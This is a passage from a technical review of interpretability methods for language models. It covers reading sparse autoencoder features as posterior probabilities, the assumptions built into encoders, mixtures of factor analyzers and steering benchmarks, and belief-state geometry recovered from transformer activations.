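The theorem requires bounded coefficients, concepts with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and outputs that together respond to every concept. It also assumes the number of concepts is known, but Cui and Xu show that the data may not determine that number. A model with an extra concept that only weakly affects the outputs can produce exactly the same data as a model without it, because a small change in the distribution of the other concepts can account for its effect. The coefficients of the other concepts stay the same, so an analyst who misses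 a weak concept can still be right about the strong ones.

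## Reading a single feature as a probability

When mixing is stochastic, even a fully known model gives only a posterior probability that the concept is present in a particular input, as with the type of a single coin. That probability depends on both the activation and how common the concept is.

A learned feature's reading on an input is its value before the encoder sets negative values to zero. Suppose that a concept is present in 1% of inputs, and that the reading follows N(0, 1) when the concept is absent and N(3, 1) when it is present. A reading of r is then exp(3r − 4.5) times as likely with the concept as without it. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are this ratio times the prior odds of 1 to 99. At r = 3 the ratio is about 90, so the posterior odds are about 90 to 99 and the posterior probability is about 0.48. An input with this reading is therefore slightly more likely to lack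 the concept than to have it, even though 3 is the average reading when the concept is present.

| Reading | Concept in 0.1% of inputs | Concept in 1% | Concept in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

The pattern is simpler in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If π is the share of inputs with the concept (its base rate), the posterior log-odds are

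3r − 4.5 + log(π/(1 − π)).

Each unit of the reading adds 3 to the log-odds, whatever the base rate. Changing the base rate adds a constant.

### Thresholds, top examples and new data

A threshold at 1.5, the midpoint between the two averages, sorts 93% of the inputs in each group correctly. In a million inputs, it flags about 9,300 of the 10,000 that have the concept, but also 66,000 that don't, so seven out of eight flags are wrong. The posterior reaches one half only at a reading of 3.03, which is the best threshold if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is nine times as bad, the best threshold is 2.3, where the posterior is 10%.

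The posterior at a threshold is also lower than the average posterior above it. Of the inputs with readings above 3, 79% have the concept, but only 48% of those with readings very close to 3 do.

Researchers often name a learned feature after the inputs on which it is largest. In our sample of a million, the 100 largest readings are all above about 5.3, and usually all 100 inputs have the concept. Of the inputs with readings between 2 and 3, only 14% have the concept, yet this range contains about a third of all inputs that have it. The name can be right even if the feature is a poor detector on ordinary inputs. To find out, one also has to look at examples from the middle of the range.

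If we use the feature on data where the concept has a base rate of 10% instead of 1%, we can correct for the change by adding 2.4 to the log-odds. We don't need labels to find the new base rate, provided the distributions of readings with and without the concept stay the same. At a base rate of 10%, 15.3% of readings exceed 1.5, and no other base rate gives this share. The correction fails if these distributions change. If every reading rises by 0.5, a reading of 3 at a base rate of 1% means a probability of 0.17 instead of 0.48.

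A larger reading isn't always stronger evidence for the concept. Suppose that readings with the concept have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. At a base rate of 1%, the posterior then peaks at 0.89 for a reading of 4 and falls to 0.02 for a reading of 6. A reading of 6 is extremely rare in both groups, since it is six standard deviations above each group's average. The posterior falls between 4 and 6 because the density of readings without the concept, which have the wider distribution, decreases more slowly over that range.

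### The usual loss as a most probable value

A sparse autoencoder reports a single number for each learned feature, and its loss shows what kind of number it is. Suppose that the activation vector z is Dc plus normal noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, where D is the dictionary. Suppose also that the entries of c are independent with a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−α|cᵢ|). The posterior density of c is then proportional to

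exp(−‖z − Dc‖²/(2σ²)) × exp(−α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)).

The most probable c makes this product as large as possible. If we take the logarithm, reverse the sign and multiply by 2σ², we see that it minimizes

‖z − Dc‖² + 2σ²α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …).

This is the usual loss, a squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty should be heavier when the activations are noisier (larger σ) or when large concept values are rarer (larger α). An autoencoder trains an encoder to approximate the solution in one step, rather than solving the problem separately for each input. Squires and Ravikumar, following Geadah and coauthors (2024), obtain exactly this loss for an encoder trained with a fixed dictionary.

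The interpretation is looser when the dictionary is trained too. Maximum likelihood would average over all possible values of c, whereas this loss uses only the best one. The scale of c is also arbitrary, so training has to limit the length of the columns of D. Otherwise, it could lower the penalty just by shrinking c and lengthening the columns to match.

In one dimension, with D = 1, we can solve the problem by hand. The most probable value is

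- z − ασ² if z is above ασ²,
- 0 if z is between −ασ² and ασ²,
- z + ασ² if z is below −ασ².

With α = σ = 1, an activation of 3 gives an estimate of 2, and an activation of 0.8 gives 0. This pull toward zero is called shrinkage. If the concept can't be negative, the estimate is max(0, z − 1), which an encoder computes when it subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero.

An estimate of 0 doesn't mean that the concept is probably absent. A Laplace prior spreads its probability over a continuum of values, so the probability that c is exactly 0 is zero both before and after we see the activation. For z = 0.8, the estimate is 0, but the posterior gives a 70% probability that c is positive, with a mean of 0.39. For z = 3, the estimate is 2, and 95% of the posterior probability lies between about 0.2 and 4.

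A prior that allows for absence must put some probability on exactly zero, as in the opening example. Even with such a prior, the most probable value can mislead. If 100 inputs each have a reading of 3, the most probable value for each is zero, meaning the concept is absent, yet about 48 of them have the concept. Using the most probable values to estimate how common the concept is among these inputs would give zero.

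A single estimate also doesn't show trade-offs between features. If two columns of D are identical and the code's entries can't be negative, the loss depends on c₁ and c₂ only through their sum. So the codes (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are equally good, and which one the autoencoder outputs is arbitrary.

### What the form of the encoder assumes

The encoder adds assumptions to those in the loss. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives them by working out which activation vectors a learned feature can be active on. A ReLU encoder sets negative values to zero, a JumpReLU encoder sets everything below a learned threshold to zero, and a TopK encoder keeps only the k largest values. The paper's own design, SpaDE, compares the activation vector with a set of learned points and gives more weight to closer ones.

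| Encoder | Where a feature is active | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | In a set of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in direction, and all need the same number of active entries |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Concepts are far apart |

We can restate the first assumption in terms of mixtures. If the activation vectors with and without a concept follow two normal distributions with the same covariance, the log-odds are a linear function of the activation vector, and the best boundary is flat. If the covariances differ, the log-odds contain squared terms and the boundary curves. Choosing an encoder therefore partly means making an assumption about the mixing kernel.

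Hindupur and colleagues tested features on normally distributed clusters in two dimensions. Some clusters were far from the origin, and others were closer in, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a far cluster but never more than 0.5 on a near one, while SpaDE features scored 1 on both. A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each occupying between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so no small k worked for all five.

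SpaDE also had the best-scoring features on activations from an image model, with perfect scores for four of ten classes. But in all these experiments each input belonged to only one concept, which is rarely true of text. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of matching an encoder to the data, and don't claim it is best everywhere.

SpaDE's entries, which are never negative and add up to one, are the proportions in which to mix its learned points. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the geometry behind them. If concepts are directions, a reconstruction can extend any distance along them, but if concepts are points, it has to lie between them. The proportions don't account for how common each concept is, so they can differ from posterior probabilities. In the opening example, with learned points at 0 and 3 and SpaDE's scaling parameter set to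 0.1, a reading of 3 gives the second point a weight of 0.95, while the posterior is 0.48.

### Autoencoders with probabilistic codes

An encoder could represent uncertainty by outputting a distribution for each entry of c. Variational autoencoders do this, usually with a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. During training, the decoder receives a random draw from this distribution, and the loss penalizes the distribution for differing from the prior.

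Squires and Ravikumar connect this approach to ordinary sparse autoencoders by letting the width of the distribution shrink to zero. They conclude that the penalty vanishes and only the reconstruction error remains. However, if the width is the same for all inputs and the prior is Laplace, the penalty approaches α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …) plus a term that depends only on the width. Dropping that term leaves the earlier loss, including the sparsity penalty.

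Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a version that adds the noise and then keeps the k largest entries. They used activations from a one-layer language model, with 256 of 2,048 features active at a time. They first examined a publicly available implementation with a fixed σ and found that it never draws a random sample. It is a TopK autoencoder with a penalty on the squared entries, which corresponds to a normal prior instead of a Laplace one. A normal prior shrinks every estimate by the same factor, so no nonzero activation becomes exactly zero. For example, if the prior and the noise both have variance 1, activations of 3 and 0.8 become 1.5 and 0.4.

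With sampling switched on, the share of variance explained dropped from 0.900 to 0.329. Removing the penalty recovered only 4% of the drop, so sampling caused nearly all of it. When Baker and Li ran the same token through the same trained model twice, the two sets of 256 active features had about 50 in common, compared with 32 for sets chosen at random. The sets differ so much because the noise is at least 80 times larger than the typical margin between the last feature selected and the next one.

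This is evidence against adding noise before a hard selection, but weaker evidence against probabilistic codes in general. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) reports better results with VAEase, a different hybrid in which the set of active entries can vary from input to input. VAEase outperformed both kinds of model it combines in tests that included finding sparse codes for language model activations. According to the paper's theorem, the best possible VAEase solution recovers the structure of data lying on several low-dimensional surfaces.

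Even a well-trained normal code doesn't contain the probability that a concept is present, because a normal distribution, like the Laplace prior, assigns zero probability to a value of exactly zero. The encoder would need a separate output for whether the feature is active to represent that probability.

### Activation vectors as mixtures of log-probabilities

The network itself may also compute posterior probabilities of concepts and store them in its activations. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue in *I Predict Therefore I Am* that language models do something like this. In their model of text, a list of discrete concepts c produces both the context x and the next token y. The concepts may depend on each other in any way, but the context and the next token are independent given the concepts.

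A language model gives token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the activation vector at the final layer and g(y) is a fixed vector for that token. Comparing two tokens therefore gives

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x).

To bring in the concepts, we use Bayes' rule, which says that p(y | x) = p(y | c) p(c | x) / p(c | x, y) for every possible c. Taking logarithms and averaging over c with weights p(c | y), we get

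log p(y | x) = Σ p(c | y) log p(c | x) + Σ p(c | y) log p(y | c) − Σ p(c | y) log p(c | x, y).

The first sum is a weighted average of the log-posteriors, with weights that don't depend on the context. The second sum doesn't depend on the context at all, and the third is a remainder. If the activation vector has m coordinates, we can write this equation for m + 1 tokens and subtract the one for y₀ from the others. As long as the m differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, we can solve for the activation vector:

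f(x) = A × (list of log p(c | x) for all c) + b − remainder.

The derivation assumes that the model predicts the next token perfectly, and it applies only to the final layer, but the main difficulty is the remainder.

The remainder disappears if the next token always reveals the concept. Suppose the concept is the language of the next word, and "le" occurs only in French and "the" only in English. Then the log-probability of "le" minus that of "the" is the log-odds of French plus a constant, so the activation vector must encode those log-odds linearly.

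Most tokens are only weak clues. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the first has probability 0.9 in French text and 0.1 in other text. As the posterior probability of French rises from 0.9 to 0.999, its log-odds rise from 2.2 to 6.9. The log-odds of the first token rise only from 1.5 to 2.2, and they can't exceed log 9 (about 2.2). Here the activation vector levels off while the log-posterior keeps changing, so the relationship between them isn't linear.

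Liu, Gong and colleagues make the opposite kind of assumption to handle the remainder. One assumption is that the posterior p(c | y) hardly differs between the chosen tokens, and another is that log p(c | x, y) hardly differs between them for any c. By Bayes' rule, the second implies that no concept changes the relative odds of these tokens by much, so neither can the context. Then f(x) and the term with the log-posteriors are both nearly constant. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the log-posteriors dominate in a model whose predictions vary with the context. It is more convincing for concepts that the next token determines. For other concepts, the evidence for a linear relationship has to come from experiments.

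If the relationship holds, it explains several familiar observations. The difference between the activation vectors for "man" and "woman" resembles the one for "king" and "queen" because switching from the first word to the second changes the same log-probabilities in both pairs. A linear classifier, or probe, can detect a concept because the concept's log-odds are a linear function of the activation vector. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, as a change in the base rate would. An increase of 2.4, for example, would raise a probability of 1% to 10% and one of 50% to 92%.

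Liu, Gong and colleagues tested this on 27 concepts, such as tense and gender, using pairs of words that differ in only one of them. For each concept they computed the average difference between the paired activation vectors and also trained a probe. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, each probe lined up with the difference vector for its own concept and not with the others. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test, because each probe was trained on the same pairs that defined its difference vector, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

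### Separating the log-probabilities

The list of log-posteriors has an entry for every combination of concept values, so five yes-or-no concepts need 32 entries. We can't calculate the probability of a single concept linearly from these entries, because we must convert the logarithms back into probabilities before adding them. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for a simpler form in which the activation vector mixes the log-posteriors of the individual concepts. Five yes-or-no concepts then need only ten entries, two per concept.

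Their argument requires the context to leave almost no uncertainty about the concepts, so that the joint posterior is close to the product of the individual ones. It infers that the logarithm of the joint posterior is close to the sum of the individual logarithms. This can fail for unlikely combinations, because a small difference between two small probabilities can be a large difference between their logarithms. Suppose that two concepts are both present with probability 0.99, both absent with probability 0.009, and each present alone with probability 0.0005. The product of the individual posteriors gives "both absent" a probability of 0.00009, which is too low by a factor of 100. The remainder is also a problem here, because the lemma that is supposed to remove it states instead that the term with the log-posteriors goes to zero.

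Liu, Gao and colleagues measured the entropy of probe predictions for the 27 concepts to check how much uncertainty remains. In the larger Pythia models it was mostly below 0.15 bits, the entropy of a prediction that is about 98% sure. But the theorem requires low uncertainty about all the concepts together. If 27 independent concepts each had an entropy of 0.15 bits, the total would be about 4 bits, as much as a choice among 16 equally likely combinations.

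Their method, ConCA, resembles a sparse autoencoder with two changes. The encoder is linear apart from a normalization step, with no ReLU. The sparsity penalty applies to a smooth function of the encoder's outputs that behaves like the exponential when they are negative, because a log-probability of 0 means a concept is certainly present, not that it is absent. However, the encoder can still produce positive numbers, which can't be log-probabilities.

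For each concept, they matched a probe's output with the learned feature that correlated with it best. The table shows the average correlation for ConCA's best-performing normalization and two sparse autoencoders. (In p-annealing, the penalty gradually becomes more like a count of the active entries.)

| Language model | ConCA | p-annealing | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
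| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

ConCA is ahead in every row, but within the Pythia family its lead over p-annealing shrinks from 0.09 to 0.05 as the models grow. The comparison also favors ConCA somewhat, because a probe's output varies on every input, while a TopK feature is exactly zero on most inputs and can't match that variation. Each method also had 32,768 features to choose from. If a concept's correlation is computed from about 100 words, the best of that many unrelated features would reach about 0.4 by chance.

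In a simulation with five known concepts, the correlation was 0.81 for ConCA and 0.64 for a sparse autoencoder. When Liu, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on the features with few examples, ConCA often did better across 113 data sets, but the differences were not statistically significant. ConCA also did better on nearly all of eight tests in which the data changed after training. Liu, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the matrix A meets the conditions under which sparsity guarantees a unique solution. So even if the activation vector is a linear mixture of log-probabilities, ConCA may not recover the right ones.

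### Intensity, probability or log-probability

The size of a learned feature could thus represent how much of a property is present (as the usual loss assumes), the probability that the concept is present, or the logarithm of that probability. Ranking inputs by feature size can't show which it is, because all three usually rise together. For example, an angrier text is also more clearly angry.

We can separate intensity from the other two by varying degree and certainty independently. "She was mildly annoyed" and "she was furious" leave no doubt that she was displeased, but they differ in degree. "She may have been furious" combines a high degree with doubt. If the feature is much larger for "furious" than for "mildly annoyed" and barely drops for "may have been furious", it behaves like an intensity. If it is about equal for the first two sentences and drops for the third, it behaves like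 a probability or a log-probability.

We can add independent clues one at a time to tell those two apart. Suppose a concept starts with a 1% probability, and each clue is ten times as likely when the concept is present.

| Clues | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 1 | 0.09 | −2.4 | −2.3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.91 | −0.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.6 |

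A probability changes most in the middle of its range and levels off at both ends. A log-probability rises steeply at first and levels off near certainty. The log-odds, which are the difference between the log-probabilities of presence and absence, rise by the same amount with every clue. An intensity needn't change, since the clues only indicate whether the concept is present. We should compare these before the encoder's ReLU sets negative values to zero, because it would make the log-odds zero in the first three rows.

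A feature may fit none of these patterns. Some networks appear to spread a posterior over several coordinates as a geometric shape, so no single feature has to contain it. A feature's scale is also arbitrary, so its value can't be read as a probability without labeled inputs. Given enough labeled inputs, we can fit the log-odds of the concept as a function of the reading. In the opening example, the fit is a straight line with slope 3 and intercept −9.1. A curve would suggest that the readings have different spreads with and without the concept. The fit is valid only for that dictionary, because another training run may produce different features. The intercept also has to be adjusted whenever the base rate changes.

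## Fitting mixtures to language model activations

A sparse autoencoder gives a number for each learned feature, but we need labeled inputs to convert that number into a probability. If we instead fit a mixture to the activation vectors, the fitted model gives the probability of each component directly. A second approach is to look for several learned features that together encode the probability of each value of a hidden variable.

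### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Activation vectors in the language model Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so the covariance matrix of a single normal component has about 8.4 million separate entries. A mixture with thousands of such components would be far too large to fit. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a smaller model, the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). It generates an activation vector x by drawing a component k with probability πₖ and then setting

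x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the component's center, z is a short list of independent standard normal numbers called factors, and Wₖ is a matrix with one column per factor. The noise ε is normal, with a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ that all components share. Component k is a normal distribution with mean μₖ and covariance WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ. With ten factors, Wₖ has 40,960 entries.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from component k is

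πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ) / (sum of the same expression over all components),

where N is the normal density. Once we know the component, we can also estimate z, which describes where x lies relative to the center.

With thousands of coordinates, these probabilities are often close to 0 or 1. Suppose two equally common components have centers that differ by a fifth of a standard deviation in every coordinate, with independent noise as the only variation. A single coordinate barely distinguishes them, but the evidence adds up over 4,096 coordinates, and the typical odds are about e⁸² to one in favor of the correct component. These odds depend on the model's assumptions. If the noise is correlated in ways that ten factors don't capture, the coordinates provide partly redundant evidence, and the model's probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

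Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures on activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each mixture had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components, with ten factors per component. They trained each one on 100 million activation vectors, so the largest mixtures averaged about 3,000 vectors per component. They started from the clusters found by K-means, a standard clustering method, and then maximized the likelihood.

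### Why the axes are arbitrary

If the activation vectors really follow a finite mixture of normals, unlimited data determine the components up to relabeling. They don't determine the columns of Wₖ, which have the same rotation ambiguity as in ordinary factor analysis. For any rotation Q,

(WₖQ)(WₖQ)ᵀ = WₖQQᵀWₖᵀ = WₖWₖᵀ,

so rotating the factors leaves the component's distribution unchanged.

For example, suppose a component has three coordinates and two factors, with columns (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives the columns (1.41, 0.71, 0) and (1.41, −0.71, 0). Both pairs contribute a variance of 4 to the first coordinate and 1 to the second, and no correlation between the two coordinates. If the first pair tracked how frightening and how old a film is, each column of the second pair would track a blend of the two.

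Both pairs span the same plane, which Shafran and colleagues regard as the meaningful object. An analyst can choose axes within it by convention, such as by taking the direction of greatest variance first, but that direction needn't correspond to a concept. Independent component analysis could determine the axes only if at most one factor were normally distributed.

The ambiguity affects some of the examples in the paper. One component covers film and fiction genres, and Shafran and colleagues list the words each column makes more likely: "fantasy" and "realms" for one, "sitcom" and "television" for another, "detective" and "spy" for a third. Another training run could find the same component with rotated columns and produce different lists. Their comparison with sparse autoencoders avoids this problem because they judge the whole offset Wₖz instead of single columns.

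### What the components contain

Some components are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Others cover a broad theme, such as the one for genres. With more components, a larger share are narrow, although most of Llama's are still broad at 32,000.

A theme often spans several components. For example, happiness and surprise have separate components that lie close together. Shafran and colleagues took 670 components from the mixtures with 8,000 components and asked a language model whether each one shared a theme with its three nearest neighbors. At least one neighbor shared a theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. So the number of components, which the analyst chose in advance, shouldn't be read as the number of concepts.

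They also compared how much of a typical activation vector each method explains in terms a person can understand. They split each vector into parts, judged whether each part made sense in context, and weighted the parts by length. The interpretable share averaged 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for sparse autoencoders. This comparison favors MFA because it has only two parts to judge, a center and an offset, while an autoencoder has many active features. The judging also differed, since human annotators assessed MFA's offsets by looking at neighboring examples, while a language model compared existing descriptions of the autoencoder features with the context.

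### Localization and steering

A better test is to change part of an activation vector and see whether the right behavior changes. Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark in which the target is either a property of a named entity (its continent, country or language) or the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A mask learned from the benchmark's training data selected the parts of MFA to change. The table gives accuracy in percent.

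| Model and target | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
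| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

PCA uses the directions of greatest variance, DBM learns a mask over the activation coordinates, and DAS uses labeled examples to find the best subspace for each target. MFA does better than the sparse autoencoder in all eight rows and better than DBM in five. It does slightly better than DAS on continents but much worse on answer positions.

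When Shafran and colleagues used only the centers on Gemma, accuracy stayed about the same for the three entity properties but fell from 80% to 39% for answer positions. Knowing the region is therefore enough to change an entity's continent, but an answer's position depends on variation within a region.

Steering moved the activation vector part of the way toward a component's center. The model then continued the phrase "I think that", and another language model rated the result for fluency and for the intended concept. On Gemma, the median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoder features. On Llama, it was about a third higher overall, but layer 8 was an exception. Adding components did not consistently improve the score. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method.

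### A broader steering test

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, September 2026) reports less favorable results. This benchmark covers concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. It draws random points from a method's representation of a concept, such as animals, and steers the model toward each one. The resulting texts should be about animals, and about many different kinds. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines relevance, fluency, diversity and how well the text follows the original instruction.

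| Model | MFA | SAE | Factor analysis | Random points around the concept's mean | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.30 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 0.32 | 1.71 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 1.75 |

MFA does better than the sparse autoencoder on the two smaller models and worse on the two larger ones. The results vary a lot by concept. For days of the week, MFA scores 0.32 on Llama against 1.40 for the autoencoder, but on Qwen it does better, with 1.55 against 0.54.

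The way Appapogu and colleagues use MFA probably limits its performance. They train a mixture with 9,000 components but represent each concept by only one, the one whose probability rises most on examples of the concept. If "animals" spans a dozen neighboring components, one can't cover it. This doesn't fully explain MFA's lower scores. A component for birds alone would still produce text about animals, yet MFA also scores lower than the autoencoder on relevance in the two larger models.

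Factor analysis is MFA with a single component. Here it is fit only to activations that come just before a word for the concept, and it beats MFA on three of the four models. This is probably because those examples already identify the region to describe, while MFA has to find that region in general text.

On Gemma-3-1B, random points around the concept's mean steer about as well as MFA, even though choosing them involves learning no directions. Good steering on this model therefore requires little more than a point in the right region. Random points do poorly on the other three models, so the directions matter there.

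### How the wrong components can steer well

Suppose the activation vectors for times of day are spread evenly around a circle. If we fit a mixture of 12 normals, each component might cover about two hours. We could name one "early morning", and moving an activation vector toward its center would make the model more likely to produce text about early morning.

However, we could rotate all 12 components by half an hour and fit the data just as well. No set of 12 is the true one, because the circle has no separate groups. The identifiability theorem doesn't apply, since an evenly filled circle is not a finite mixture of normals. The components would still pass tests of interpretation and steering, because each one describes a real neighborhood. A good score therefore shows that a component's center lies in a useful place, but not that the network has a boundary between that component and the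 next.

For days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues also fitted a closed curve through the average activation for each day. On Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93, compared with 1.51 for MFA. This is consistent with the days lying along a curve, although the curve had the advantage of being fitted with labeled examples of every day.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A hidden variable can also leave a geometric pattern that has nothing to do with clusters. In a hidden Markov model, for example, an observer who knows the model can keep a probability for each hidden state and update the list after every token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this list a belief state. If η is the current list and T⁽ˣ⁾ᵢⱼ is the probability of producing token x while moving from state i to state j, the new list is

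η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

In one of their examples, the sequence repeats a three-token cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. The hidden state is the position in the cycle. We don't know where in the cycle the sequence starts, so each position has probability 1/3 before the first token.

| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Probability that the next token is 1 |
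|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token, but a good predictor has to distinguish them because they give different predictions for later tokens.

Three probabilities that sum to one define a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the center represents equal probabilities. For k states, the triangle generalizes to a simplex, which has k corners and k − 1 dimensions.

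Representing a belief over three states takes at least two directions in activation space. If the reading along one direction is 0 when the observer is certain of state A, 1 for state B and 2 for state C, and changes linearly in between, then an even split between A and C also gives 1, the same as certainty about B. Any other choice of values has the same problem, because one of the three readings always lies between the other two or equals one of them, so some mixture of those two states reproduces it. An analyst who examines learned features one at a time could therefore miss the belief even if the network represents it perfectly.

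Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on text generated by hidden Markov models. They used linear regression to predict the belief from the activation vector. For one three-state process, the correct beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, and the regression recovered it from a two-dimensional part of the final layer. The fit held up on inputs not used for the regression and improved during training. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern disappeared.

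In another process, many beliefs give the same next-token prediction. No single layer contained the full pattern for this process, but all the layers together did. Distances between the recovered points closely followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) but only weakly followed the differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

### Which hidden states are the right ones?

Shai, Marzen and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text. For example, splitting one state into two identical copies adds a corner to the simplex without changing the text. They expect networks to use the smallest model that can generate the text.

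Choosing the smallest model doesn't always determine where the corners are. If S is an invertible matrix whose rows each sum to one, we can replace the starting belief η with ηS and every T⁽ˣ⁾ with S⁻¹T⁽ˣ⁾S without changing the probability of any text. Each S cancels with the S⁻¹ next to it, and the last S drops out because its rows sum to one. If all the entries of η and the T⁽ˣ⁾ are positive, the new entries are too as long as S is close enough to the identity, so the result is another valid model with the same number of states.

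The new beliefs are a linear function of the old ones, so linear regression recovers both equally well. The data then determine the plane that contains the triangle but don't fully determine the position of its corners, which is similar to the rotation problem in MFA. This ambiguity exists because these models draw the token and the next state together. The hidden Markov models covered by Allman and colleagues, in which the token depends only on the current state, are generically identifiable.

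Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, also use generalized models whose states need not be probabilities. In one experiment, five independent hidden processes jointly produced each token. Tracking all their combinations would take 242 dimensions, compared with ten for tracking each process separately. During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in activations fell to about ten, and each process had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. If real language models do the same, we can look for beliefs in small groups of related features.

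### Controls for belief read-outs

A regression can recover beliefs from a network's activations even if the network never learned to compute them. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on four-state hidden Markov models. In the version where the tokens revealed the most about the state, a regression on the activations predicted the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.925. But the regression did almost as well on an untrained network of the same design. The average error, measured by KL divergence (zero for a perfect match), was 0.029 for the trained network and 0.032 for the untrained one. Predicting the beliefs from just the last four tokens gave a lower error of 0.027.

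In these processes, recent tokens contain most of the evidence about the state, and even a network with random weights passes information about the tokens to its activation vector. A good read-out is therefore convincing only if it beats read-outs from an untrained network and from a short history of tokens. The improvement during training that Shai, Marzen and colleagues observed is evidence of this kind. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) go further and trace part of the updating to the network's attention heads, which move information between tokens.

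*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) brings the test closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea used Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 short documents, steering it at each token with one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. The active direction was the hidden state. At each step it had a 95% chance of staying the same, and otherwise it moved to one of its two neighbors on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone.

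A linear read-out from the new model predicted the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The state it rated most probable was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. A control model, trained on text where the state jumped to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the read-out's accuracy therefore comes from recognizing the style of each state, and only the remaining 0.08 reflects knowledge of the ring. The two models did equally well before the first change of state in a document, when knowing the ring can't help, which makes it more likely that the small difference comes from real belief updating.

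### Searching for beliefs in Gemma-2-9B

Researchers don't choose the hidden variables in an ordinary language model, so they have no correct beliefs to compare with. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses a three-step search for such variables in one layer of Gemma-2-9B.

1. Take the 16,384 directions of a public sparse autoencoder and sort them into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.
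2. For each group, look at the part of the activation vector that its features rebuild, and fit a simplex to it. Each point then has coordinates that describe it as a weighted average of the corners.
3. Keep the groups that fit a simplex with at least three corners, since a simplex with two corners is only a line.

This left 13 groups of 4 to 26 features, 11 with three corners and two with four. As controls, Levinson put random groups of features through the same screening, and three passed.

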